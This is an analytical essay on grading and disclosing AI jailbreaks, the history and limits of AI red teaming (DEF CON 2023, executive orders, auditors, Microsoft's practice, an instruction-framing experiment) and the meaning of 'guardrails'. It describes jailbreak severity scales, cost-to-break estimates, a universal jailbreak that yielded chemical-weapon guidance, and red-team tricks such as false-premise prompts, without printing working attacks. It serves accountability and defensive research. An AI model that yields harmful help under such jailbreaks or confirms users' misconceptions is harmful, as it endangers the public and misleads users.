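A reviewer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. The reviewer can raise this level, for instance if a fix will take a long time, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the reviewer stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

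Anthropic's worked example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. Suppose a jailbreak had got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large, so the level would have been high. If someone used the same jailbreak to find the same flaw today, it would rate CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and attackers would gain nothing.

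By this rule, Amazon's finding about Fable would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything Amazon elicited. The rule is a sensible measure of added risk, but it makes each company's rating depend on its competitors. If a rival sells a capable model with poor safeguards, attackers can already get help there, so a jailbreak of a better-protected model gives them less. Poor safeguards across the industry therefore make each company's own jailbreaks look milder. The ratings depend a good deal on whether reviewers count a rival's jailbroken model among the tools attackers already have.

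*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, takes almost the opposite approach. Its score runs from 0 to 10, with 25% of the weight on the share of companies affected, 15% on the share of models affected, 30% on the share of subjects for which the method works, and 30% on the quality of the answers. A jailbreak that affects three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with answers of 80% quality, scores 6.95. Working on every company's models raises a method's score, even if the answers give an attacker no new information.

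In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own framework for grading jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS and lists capability gain, scope and ease of deployment among its criteria. These are close to three of Anthropic's four criteria, so the largest developers may be converging on one scale.

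Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A severity score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, or what an intruder could reach through it. The US cybersecurity agency no longer bases federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a procedure that takes more of this into account. Jailbreak scores could have the same weakness, since one method might work equally well on a shop's chatbot and on an AI agent that controls a company's servers.

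### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI rates AI models' safeguards by the estimated cost, in dollars, of breaking them. "Every frontier AI model has a price to break," according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which announced the results. In July 2026, FAR.AI's testers tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 expert ones on each of four models, using harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one of these fields, and estimated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search.

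| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert ones | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

About one random jailbreak in 16 was universal on Grok, so an attacker would not have to search for long. For Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI could estimate only a minimum. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 consecutive failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as about 0.3%. A different method may also succeed where these failed. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

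A price has some advantages over the language of break-ins. It comes in degrees, so a developer can aim to make an attack too expensive to be worthwhile. It also draws attention to the attacker's alternatives. If Fable refuses a request, the attacker can try Grok, so the public's safety depends heavily on the cheapest capable model. FAR.AI puts much of the blame for a jailbreak on developers who haven't adopted defences that their competitors already use. Under its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a model need only withstand well-known kinds of attack by using such defences.

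The results for Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol make it hard for other developers to argue that this is impossible. However, Fable's safeguards also interrupted many harmless sessions. Progress can also be uneven. Timm and colleagues found that the number of experts' universal jailbreaks for biological weapons fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other fields stayed about the same or rose.

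The dollar figures reflect the cost of searching with FAR.AI's tools, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cautions that buyers on a market would not necessarily pay that much. The figures don't measure how much harm the answers could do, which a severity score is meant to capture. A government or a successful criminal gang could easily afford $14,000. An attacker who wants one particular answer doesn't need a universal jailbreak and may pay less.

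### Who grades a jailbreak and who hears about it

FAR.AI is independent of the developers, though it also tests models for many of them before release. When outsiders report a jailbreak to a developer, the developer usually grades its severity. Rich Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, object that developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to boast that their models withstood outside testing. People who report jailbreaks have the opposite incentive, because severe findings bring bounties and attention. A public scale would make it harder for either side to distort the grade, especially if a third party applied it.

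The newsletter Resilient Cyber raises the same concern about who owns the scale, and argues for the scoring system that OWASP, a non-profit for software security, is developing for AI in general. Its author discloses that he is a founding member of that project. His concern is still valid, because people would be equally wary of a software company that maintained the scale for rating its own flaws.

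The dispute over secrecy is sharper. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which researchers must apply to join. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the companies grade their findings by unpublished criteria. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. A researcher who finds a method that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies.

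Companies have good reason to keep some jailbreaks secret. Anyone can use a published jailbreak at once, and a fix for one version may not stop a close variant. A method that one developer has blocked may also still work on another's model. Anthropic's severity scale reflects this by giving a method zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and full marks if it is public. Publishing a jailbreak therefore raises its severity on this scale. The scoring describes the danger fairly, but it could also make silence look like a safety measure when it mainly protects a company's reputation.

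Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to be able to describe a jailbreak publicly in general terms once the developer has fixed it or has had reasonable time to do so, and to tell governments and other affected companies sooner. Software security has long worked roughly this way. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of flaws, brought the affected companies together and published advisories once the flaws were fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks, which would also grade them.

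Google, by contrast, doesn't accept jailbreaks in its programme for reporting security flaws because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It asks people to report bad answers through the product itself. Google's reasoning has some merit, since a developer can't repair a learned tendency as it would a faulty line of code. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. They also tried Google's reporting buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreaking method and no promise of a response.

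Other companies can be harder to reach. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak that had produced detailed guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that companies avoid acknowledging such reports for fear of lawsuits, because a record of a known danger can help a plaintiff prove negligence. They have no direct evidence that this explains xAI's silence, but the concern is realistic, since part of the Raines' case depends on when OpenAI learned that its safeguards weakened in long conversations.

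Anthropic has shown that a more open arrangement is possible with its channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable, which it opened after the government forced the model's withdrawal. Researchers aren't paid, but they don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference from Anthropic's weapons programme to outside pressure, because the risk from weapons is no smaller. Anthropic could answer that a leaked weapons jailbreak might do damage that a later patch couldn't undo, but this wouldn't justify permanent secrecy about jailbreaks it has fixed.

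Some researchers want to drop the idea of a break-in from the reporting process. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) ask for legal protection, a standard report form and a coordination centre for "flaws" of every kind, including bad mental health advice and sexual images of people who never consented to them. The broader word covers a chatbot that fails a user who wasn't trying to bypass any safeguards, and it directs attention to the product's maker. In July 2026, researchers from six universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, though developers don't have to respond to the reports.

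## Red teaming as proof of safety: DEF CON 2023 and the Biden executive order

Outsiders mostly report flaws after a model is on sale. To show that a model is safe before then, a developer usually points to its red team's work. US policy relied heavily on red teams from 2023 to 2025, and European law now requires similar tests. The testers may be employees, crowdworkers, conference visitors or other AI models, although the name "red team" suggests a determined enemy.

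### From war games to chatbots

In the early nineteenth century, Prussian officers trained with a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for their own forces and red pieces for the enemy. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the red team to this game. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, credit the US military with the term and attribute the colour to the Cold War, when the enemy was the Soviet Union. They also mention an older parallel, the devil's advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed from the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood.

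After the intelligence failures over the September 2001 attacks and Iraq, the Pentagon set up formal red teams and a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to question assumptions and argue against the prevailing view. The school's manual has been called both the *Red Team Handbook* and the *Applied Critical Thinking Handbook*. In computer security, the National Security Agency began using red teams in the 1980s to test classified systems. A modern security red team attacks software, but it may also send staff fake emails or try to walk into the building, and it tests whether the defenders notice.

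A red team of this kind tests the whole organisation and works for someone who has a decision to make. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) quotes a general definition in which the purpose is to help that person make "a better-informed decision" or a more robust product. Military leaders haven't always wanted this help. In the Millennium Challenge, a large US war game in 2002, the retired general playing the enemy sank much of the American fleet, and the organisers then refloated it and restricted what he could do. He still reported to people who could have changed the plan.

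In AI, red teaming mostly means typing prompts into a finished model to provoke bad answers. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) reached this conclusion in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* from 26 interviews and observation of three public events. They note that people who had done red teaming in other fields often objected to calling this red teaming. Someone who tests a medical chatbot this way can show that it gives dangerous advice, but can't find out why the company thought it was ready for patients or whether anyone reads the complaints. The tester may also not know who will receive the findings.

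### What happened at DEF CON in 2023

The best-known AI red-teaming exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Sven Cattell, one of the organisers, recounts its history in AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*. He had the idea in 2022, after visitors to the conference enjoyed making image generators go wrong. AI companies showed some interest until ChatGPT came out and users began posting its worst answers online. The companies then wanted nothing to do with more hackers, and by the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel the exercise.

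Austin Carson of SeedAI, a group that campaigns for wider access to AI, helped revive the plan, and the White House science office backed it. The companies signed up on the condition that the organisers would hide which model was which and wait six months before disclosing what people had found. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the eight model suppliers as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI.

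The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models over two and a half days, choosing from 21 tasks. When participants thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for grading. The graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, which is 42%, although the slides give the rate as 45.39%. The three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500.

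The success rates for individual tasks come from ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found*, an article about the organisers' 2024 report.

| Task: get the model to... | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Do a sum wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Describe a place that doesn't exist | 1,069 | 61% |
| Invent or misstate a US law | 435 | 45% |
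| Treat a minority and a majority group inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
| Say that some group of people is less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

These percentages don't measure how often the models fail, because people were trying to cause failures and submitted only the conversations they thought had worked. Accepted submissions amount to about 15% of all conversations. The number of conversations for each task also reflects what people enjoyed. The most popular task, getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, attracted 2,350 conversations, about twelve times as many as the task on inconsistent treatment of groups.

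Reporters drew different conclusions. CyberScoop wrote from the conference that the event had shown wide gaps in the models' safety systems. ITPro Today concluded from the later report that chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but very easy to lead into saying false things. One familiar trick failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question that contained a factual error worked much better. When one participant asked about the economic effects of Qatar's iron production, wrongly calling the country the world's biggest producer, the chatbot replied that Qatar had large reserves of ore.

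Anyone might ask a question like that by accident. The organisers found that the most successful strategies were hard to tell apart from ordinary prompting, and that innocent users may steer a model into telling them what they want to hear. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of their report, which includes these findings. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the report, told ITPro Today that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm people's misconceptions.

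Although the exercise was named after an enemy, it drew attention to people with no hostile intent. This counts against the idea that the term "red team" makes testers overlook ordinary users. However, the organisers had based their tasks on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and several tasks were about plain mistakes. In the abstract of a 2024 talk, reproduced in tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024*, Cattell called his event "the misnamed Generative Red Team". He argued that testing for bias isn't really red teaming, because there is no adversary.

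### What became of the findings

Alan Mislove of the White House science office gave the official view on 29 August 2023 in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023). He wrote that the organisers would pass the data to the companies so that they could improve their models, and that outside red teaming would be "a key method for increasing transparency and accountability for AI companies". The organisers were still analysing the results, so the event had succeeded as a demonstration before anyone knew much about its findings.

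The companies received a large set of conversations, and the organisers later made the data available to other researchers. But the published data don't identify the models, some of which were research models with little safety training and others complete products with extra safety layers. The companies may have fixed many of the problems, but readers can't tell whose model excused forced labour, or test that company's next model to see whether it has improved.

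The eight companies probably wouldn't have taken part without anonymity, given that none had been interested a few months earlier. Anonymity was a reasonable concession for a first attempt, and more than 2,000 people learned something about how chatbots fail. But the event did little for accountability, because the public can't hold an unnamed company responsible.

The 2024 event was smaller and better designed to get flaws fixed. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) calls it "less flashy and more procedural". Participants tested a single named model, OLMo, against its own documentation, which required a clear statement of what the model was supposed to do but did not require an enemy. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 people prepared 200 reports of flaws, defined as any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope. The organisers paid more than $7,000 in bounties,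 and the model's makers gave participants feedback as they worked.

In February 2025 DEF CON criticized AI red teaming in its *Hackers' Almanack*, under the heading "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". Cattell explained there that red teaming traditionally looks for unknown problems, while policymakers who ask for it in AI mostly get evaluations, which test for known ones. No company can write enough tests to cover every use of a model. He wanted developers to state what a model is for and then accept reports of flaws continuously, as software companies do. According to Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025), political leaders and AI executives were meeting in Paris the week the almanack came out, and governments around the world had been urging companies to rely on red teaming.

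### The executive order, the EU's AI Act and the auditors

President Joe Biden made red teaming part of federal policy with Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, before the organisers of the DEF CON exercise had published their report. Singh and colleagues quote the order's definition of AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". According to the order, this testing often takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developers. Dedicated red teams usually carry it out, using "adversarial methods" to look for problems such as "harmful or discriminatory outputs", unforeseen behaviour and possible misuse.

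This definition covers bias and accidents as well as attacks, so it avoids the narrow focus on enemies that the name suggests. But it doesn't require the testers to be independent, so a company's own staff could do all the testing.

The reporting duty was narrower than the definition and applied only to developers of models that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. Until officials settled on better criteria, this meant models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, beyond any publicly known model at the time. The developers had to give the government their red-team test results and describe what they had done in response. NIST was to write guidelines for the testing.

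Singh and colleagues and ITPro Today both describe this as a requirement to carry out red teaming, but the order's wording is closer to a requirement to report the results. It also set no pass mark, so a company could have complied by reporting serious failures and then releasing the model anyway. The reporting duty was still worth having, since a company might otherwise keep alarming results to itself. President Donald Trump revoked the order, including the reporting duty, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

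The EU's AI Act, which member governments approved in May 2024, uses the term "adversarial testing" and gives red teaming as an example. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, must carry out and document such tests to find and reduce those risks. Singh and colleagues point out that these developers must also disclose how they set up the tests. The duty to reduce the risks matters more than the more neutral term. American developers had to tell the government what they had done about a failure, but the reporting duty didn't require them to act. European law also lets developers do the testing themselves.

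According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The White House borrowed the word "auditor" from accounting, and it is a better word than "red team" for evidence that outsiders can trust. A financial auditor is supposed to be independent of the company, compares its books with a published standard, and signs an opinion that investors can rely on, whereas "red team" implies only that somebody tried hard to find a failure.

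The AI auditors may not live up to the name. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors, so it is unclear what standards the auditors will use. Companies will also choose their own auditors, an arrangement that has led to scandals in accounting. And an auditor working through a list of requirements can easily miss a failure that nobody thought to put on the list, while a good red team might find it. The best use of an auditor may be to check whether the red team had enough time and access, and whether the company fixed what the team found.

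### Security theatre

"Security theatre" means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, apply the term to some of the claims made for red teaming. They surveyed how organisations do it and found little agreement about its purpose, its methods or what should happen to the results. They accept that companies may use it effectively in private, but they object to officials and companies offering it as an answer to every risk when the public definitions are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has done it well. They propose questions that any team should answer about its exercise, to make exercises easier to compare.

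This is a strong criticism of red teaming as proof of safety, but a much weaker one of red teaming as a way to find faults. A test with no agreed method can find dangerous faults, but it can't show that none remain.

Majumdar and colleagues think most AI red teams are testing the wrong thing. They want a red team at each of seven stages in a system's life, from the first proposal to its retirement. At the proposal stage, it would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, and at the design stage, how people might come to rely on the system too much. They see looking for ways to break a finished model as a small part of the job. Their criticism comes partly from an insider, since Majumdar founded the group whose members wrote most of the early tasks for the DEF CON exercise.

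One objection is that much of this is ordinary good management, and that calling every sceptical question "red teaming" would make a vague term even vaguer. Their point about what happens afterwards is harder to dispute. They want companies to record each problem, decide how urgent it is, fix it, and check that the fix hasn't caused another. Without this, they write, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise". Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* likewise asks OpenAI to be more open about how it acts on its red teams' findings.

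### Whose values and whose labour

Gillespie and colleagues are more interested in the people involved. They write that AI companies readily admit that their models will produce harmful content, but rarely explain how they decide what counts as harmful. They compare this with the early years of social media, when platforms asked their own engineers to judge what was harmful and so underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. A red team can find only the harms that its members recognise. The organisers of the DEF CON exercise had this problem at a trial event at Howard University, where Cattell couldn't grade some submissions because he lacked the cultural background.

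The work can also be unpleasant. A red-teamer may have to imagine being a trafficker or a terrorist, write what that person would write, and then read the model's answer. Gillespie and colleagues worry that this could cause lasting psychological harm, as content moderation has. Employees may not feel able to refuse the work, crowdworkers have fewer protections, and volunteers depend on whatever support the organisers provide. Gillespie and colleagues add that "red-teaming" is often used as a verb, which makes it easy to forget that a team of people does it.

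Cattell writes in his recap that the organisers had a therapist on call at DEF CON and that nobody asked for one, and he doesn't think distress is a concern with commercial text models. Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may need help without asking for it. They are right that an unused therapist proves little, and a weekend of getting chatbots to make arithmetic mistakes is also poor evidence about people who do the work full-time. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that there is little research on the psychological effects of red teaming, and their essay presents observations rather than new data.

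Companies could spare people the work of attacking models by having AI do it, but someone still has to review the results. Gillespie and colleagues fear that automation would make the remaining workers less visible and divert money from looking after them.

### Microsoft's defence

The most detailed published defence of red teaming comes from Microsoft, where Gillespie and colleagues also work. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the work of a team the company set up in 2018. They agree with several of the criticisms. They test whole products as well as models, because an attacker may get in through an out-of-date video component without touching the AI. They also play users who mean no harm, such as someone in distress seeking help from a chatbot. They think the same harmful content is probably worse when a model produces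 it for an innocent user than for an attacker, and they complain that most safety research considers only attackers.

They also object to confusing red teaming with benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, so it makes models easy to compare but covers only harms that somebody has already thought of. A red team can look for new ones. For example, the Microsoft team connected a language model to speech software to see whether it could run a telephone scam from start to finish. Findings like this can later become benchmark questions.

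Bullwinkel and colleagues answer the charge of theatre with the break-fix cycle. Testers attack the model, developers fix what they can, and the testers attack again, for as many rounds as it takes to make the model hard to break. Microsoft did this with its Phi-3 models. The aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth, which is also the thinking behind FAR.AI's estimates of what a jailbreak costs. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't claim that the process ever ends in a safe model. They expect today's prompt injections to come mostly under control, as happened with buffer overflows, a software flaw that was widespread in the early 2000s.

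This is a good account of what red teaming is for, and it replaces a single reassuring test with continual repair. But it depends on the repairs being made, and Microsoft's red team identifies risks and leaves the remedies to the product teams. Of the paper's five case studies, only the one about the video component describes a repair. The other problems may also have been fixed, but the paper gives much more evidence of finding risks than of fixing them. The paper is also Microsoft's description of its own work, so it can't show how well the cycle works at companies with smaller teams or less patience.

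### How testers picture a model

In December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who were prominent in online discussions of how to make language models misbehave. Most people doing this work had not yet settled on a name for it. Some participants worked at Microsoft or Google, and one managed inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers asked open-ended questions, asked many participants to demonstrate what they did, and then sorted the transcripts into themes.

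The researchers asked participants what they would call the activity. Six said "prompt engineering", four "red teaming", four "prompt injection" and only two "jailbreaking". At least 18 other terms came up, including alchemy and spellcasting. The researchers later chose "red teaming" because participants described searching for limits by hand, without malice and with a lot of shared effort. One participant distinguished it from prompt engineering, which gets a model to do what you want, by saying that a red-teamer wants something the model's creators did not want.

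The researchers also collected the metaphors people used. The most common group treated the model as a fortress. People spoke of "getting around the walls", bypassing a guard or reaching "the other side of the barrier". The next most common group treated the model as an object that one can push into a corner. Others spoke of a vehicle to steer, a material to bend, a deity to invoke, or a cake with morality baked into it. A few spoke of a captive or servant. One of these people used the jailbreak metaphor with the model as the prisoner, finding it difficult "to get it to break out".

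The finding is suggestive, but "fortress" is the researchers' label and appears in none of the phrases they list under it. Those phrases come from seven people, and some would fit under other labels. The researchers put one, "boundary crossing", under both fortress and landscape. They didn't set out to count opinions, and they recruited people who already enjoyed getting past limits. The interviews also can't show whether people look for holes because they picture a fortress, or talk about walls because they have spent weeks looking for holes.

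Still, the fortress metaphor fits what critics say AI red teaming leaves out. It includes attackers outside and a wall to test, but has no obvious place for a user who gets a wrong answer about Qatar, or for the committee that approved the product. The deity and cake metaphors have no obvious place for them either, but those metaphors are not the basis of a testing industry.

### An experiment on instructions

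*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) tests how far the wording of a red team's instructions affects what the team finds. It begins with a review of 228 published exercises and methods. Only 38 relied on people and 190 were automated, although Inie and colleagues had made working by hand part of their definition of red teaming. The instructions differed in thirteen ways. Some were little more than "make the AI behave badly", while others ran to hundreds of words, with a list of harms and criteria for each. Two teams could therefore test the same model for the same kind of harm under instructions that had almost nothing in common.

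The researchers took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute and the South Korean university KAIST. They had a language model rewrite each set for physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy, with three levels of precision for each. For physical harm, the levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and instructions for making a particular poison. That gave 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version and tried them on five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. After the researchers discarded failed responses, 20,812 remained. Another AI model scored each response out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a success.

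| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate | Did the researchers assign it? |
|---|---|---|
| Precision about the harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% | Yes |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% | No |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% | No |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% | No |

For physical harm and harm to autonomy, the attack success rate fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. The overall rate rose again at the most specific level only because of psychological harm, where the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. Against GLM-5.2, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, but only about 5% did when they were more precise. A team with precise instructions could therefore have reported a much safer model than a team with broad ones, though it would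 have been looking for worse harms.

Feffer and colleagues compared these effects with the effect of switching to a different model. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of model by about 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The kind of harm testers looked for therefore mattered nearly as much as the model they tested, though the comparison is rough because it covers only three kinds of harm and five models. All the factors together explained only about a tenth of the variation between attacks.

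The results for examples and definitions look striking but are less certain. The researchers compared instructions that already had examples with instructions that didn't, rather than adding or removing examples themselves. All the instructions came from five sources, so any other difference between the sources could explain the gap. The effect of definitions was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). Long instructions did better than short ones in the raw figures, but worse once the researchers adjusted for other factors. The main patterns did reappear when the researchers used a leading commercial model as attacker and as target.

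Feffer and colleagues compare their results to the framing effect in psychology, but the comparison is loose because asking for psychological instead of physical harm changes the task as well as the description. The researchers didn't assign the features closest to pure wording, such as length. The experiment therefore shows that the content of a red team's instructions affects what the team finds, but it provides weaker evidence about the effect of their wording. It also used no human testers, and language models are known to be sensitive to details of wording that a person might ignore.

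A company that reports few failures of some kind may not have asked its red teamers to look for them, so readers need to see the instructions as well as the results. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a company that can't publish its instructions safely should at least describe them. A rule that requires companies to report red-team results, as the 2023 order did, would be more useful if it also covered the instructions.

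The experiment does not test the term "red team", because no version replaced it with another name. The review suggests an easy way to test it. Instructions for AI attackers usually begin by assigning a role, such as "expert red-teaming assistant". Researchers could change that role to "auditor" or "product tester", keep every other word the same, and see whether the attacker looks for different failures. Running the experiment with people would be slower and more expensive, but it could show whether testers who think of themselves as a red team spend less time on the mistakes that ordinary users run into.

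## Guardrails: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and Grok's sexualised images

When a red team finds a failure, the developer usually adds or strengthens what politicians and journalists call a guardrail. On a road, a guardrail is a fixed steel barrier that drivers can see. The usual American standard requires it to withstand crash tests with a small car and a pickup truck at about 100 kilometres an hour. Engineers also treat the guardrail itself as a hazard, so they install one only where hitting it would be less dangerous than leaving the road, and where they can't flatten the slope or move the obstacle instead.

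A guardrail is therefore a last resort on a road that is otherwise fit to drive on. It is designed to stop drivers from going over the edge by accident, not on purpose.

Staff at dxw, a British digital agency, argued in June 2026 about whether to stop using the word "guardrails" with clients. According to dxw's *Do we need to stop talking about ‘AI guardrails’?*, those who wanted to drop it pointed out that when a physical barrier fails, people can usually see where and why. An AI guardrail may be only a sternly worded instruction to the model, or a second model checking the first, and nobody is sure how likely it is to fail. Yet the word leads clients to think a bad outcome, such as an AI deleting a live database, can't happen. These staff would rather talk about threat models, costs and appetite for risk, as they do with other software.

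Their colleagues replied that people can climb over balcony rails and that motorway barriers corrode. "Guardrail" is also in the dictionary, and people already use it for legal and constitutional limits, so trying to replace it might be a waste of effort. Both sides agreed to be open about the risks, whatever they call the controls.

Real barriers do fail, as defenders of the term "guardrail" say. But a highway engineer can say what kind of collision a barrier has survived, and AI developers can seldom be so precise about a safeguard. The jailbreak tests that FAR.AI ran on four models in July 2026 are about the closest thing AI has to a crash test. A developer who wanted to justify calling a safeguard a "guardrail" could publish similar results.

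### From classifiers to treaties

The measures that people call guardrails have little in common, and they fail in different ways.

| Example | What it does | How outsiders might learn that it had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training or a classifier | Makes a harmful answer less likely | A tester or user gets a harmful answer |
| A clause in a customer's contract | Forbids certain uses | The customer admits it or someone leaks it |
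| A law | Forbids certain conduct and sets penalties | A regulator investigates |
| An understanding between governments | Depends on what they agreed | They can't, unless the governments publish it |

Only the first kind actually blocks anyone, and even that doesn't always work. In *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l'IA »*, Guillaud (2026) summarises an October 2026 MIT Technology Review article by the journalist Arthur Holland Michel, who argues that people rely too heavily on AI models to refuse. Refusals are probabilistic, he writes, so they can never be fully dependable. When the psychologist Ryan McBain repeatedly asked a leading model the same sensitive questions about suicide, it usually refused but occasionally answered.

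Researchers also can't fully trace which of a model's internal activations produce a refusal. Michel compares this to a mechanic telling him that nobody knows exactly what happens when he presses his brake pedal.

Developers respond by adding layers, as Anthropic did with the classifiers on Claude Fable 5. The industry has another metaphor for this, the Swiss cheese model, in which every slice has holes but a stack of slices might have none that go all the way through. It is more accurate than "guardrail" because it includes the holes. It also shows that extra layers help only if they don't all miss the same attacks. If three layers each independently missed one attack in ten, one in 1,000 would get through, but if all three missed the same attacks, one in ten still would. Extra layers also cost money and use electricity.

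Michel also worries that the better a model becomes at refusing, the more useful it is to someone who wants to suppress ideas that threaten only the people who make the rules. He accepts that refusals are necessary, so his argument is mainly about who decides what a model refuses and whether the public can see that decision, as everyone can see a guardrail on a road.

In diplomacy, "guardrails" can mean almost nothing. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said they had agreed that "joint guardrails" for AI were needed. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), he gave no details, and China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". The vague word may have helped the two leaders start talking, but outsiders cannot tell what either government has promised to do.

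### Who called Anthropic's limits guardrails

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the second kind of guardrail, a contract clause. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets without a human. That autumn, during talks about a new deployment, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on these two uses. These facts, which neither side disputed, come from Judge Rita Lin's ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary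 Judgment* (2026).

Journalists described the limits as barriers and lines. Tom's Hardware's *Claude won't be allowed to engage in mass surveillance* describes Anthropic as "refusing to lower guardrails". TechRadar's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request* calls the limits "safety rails", and Scientific American called them "two red lines". Lin herself once referred to the company's "proposed guardrails".

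Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was less consistent. In a January essay he called for "bright red lines" and "guardrails" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 26 February, he called the two limits "safeguards" and "exceptions", and used "guardrails" only for the protections that fully autonomous weapons would need, which he said "don't exist today".

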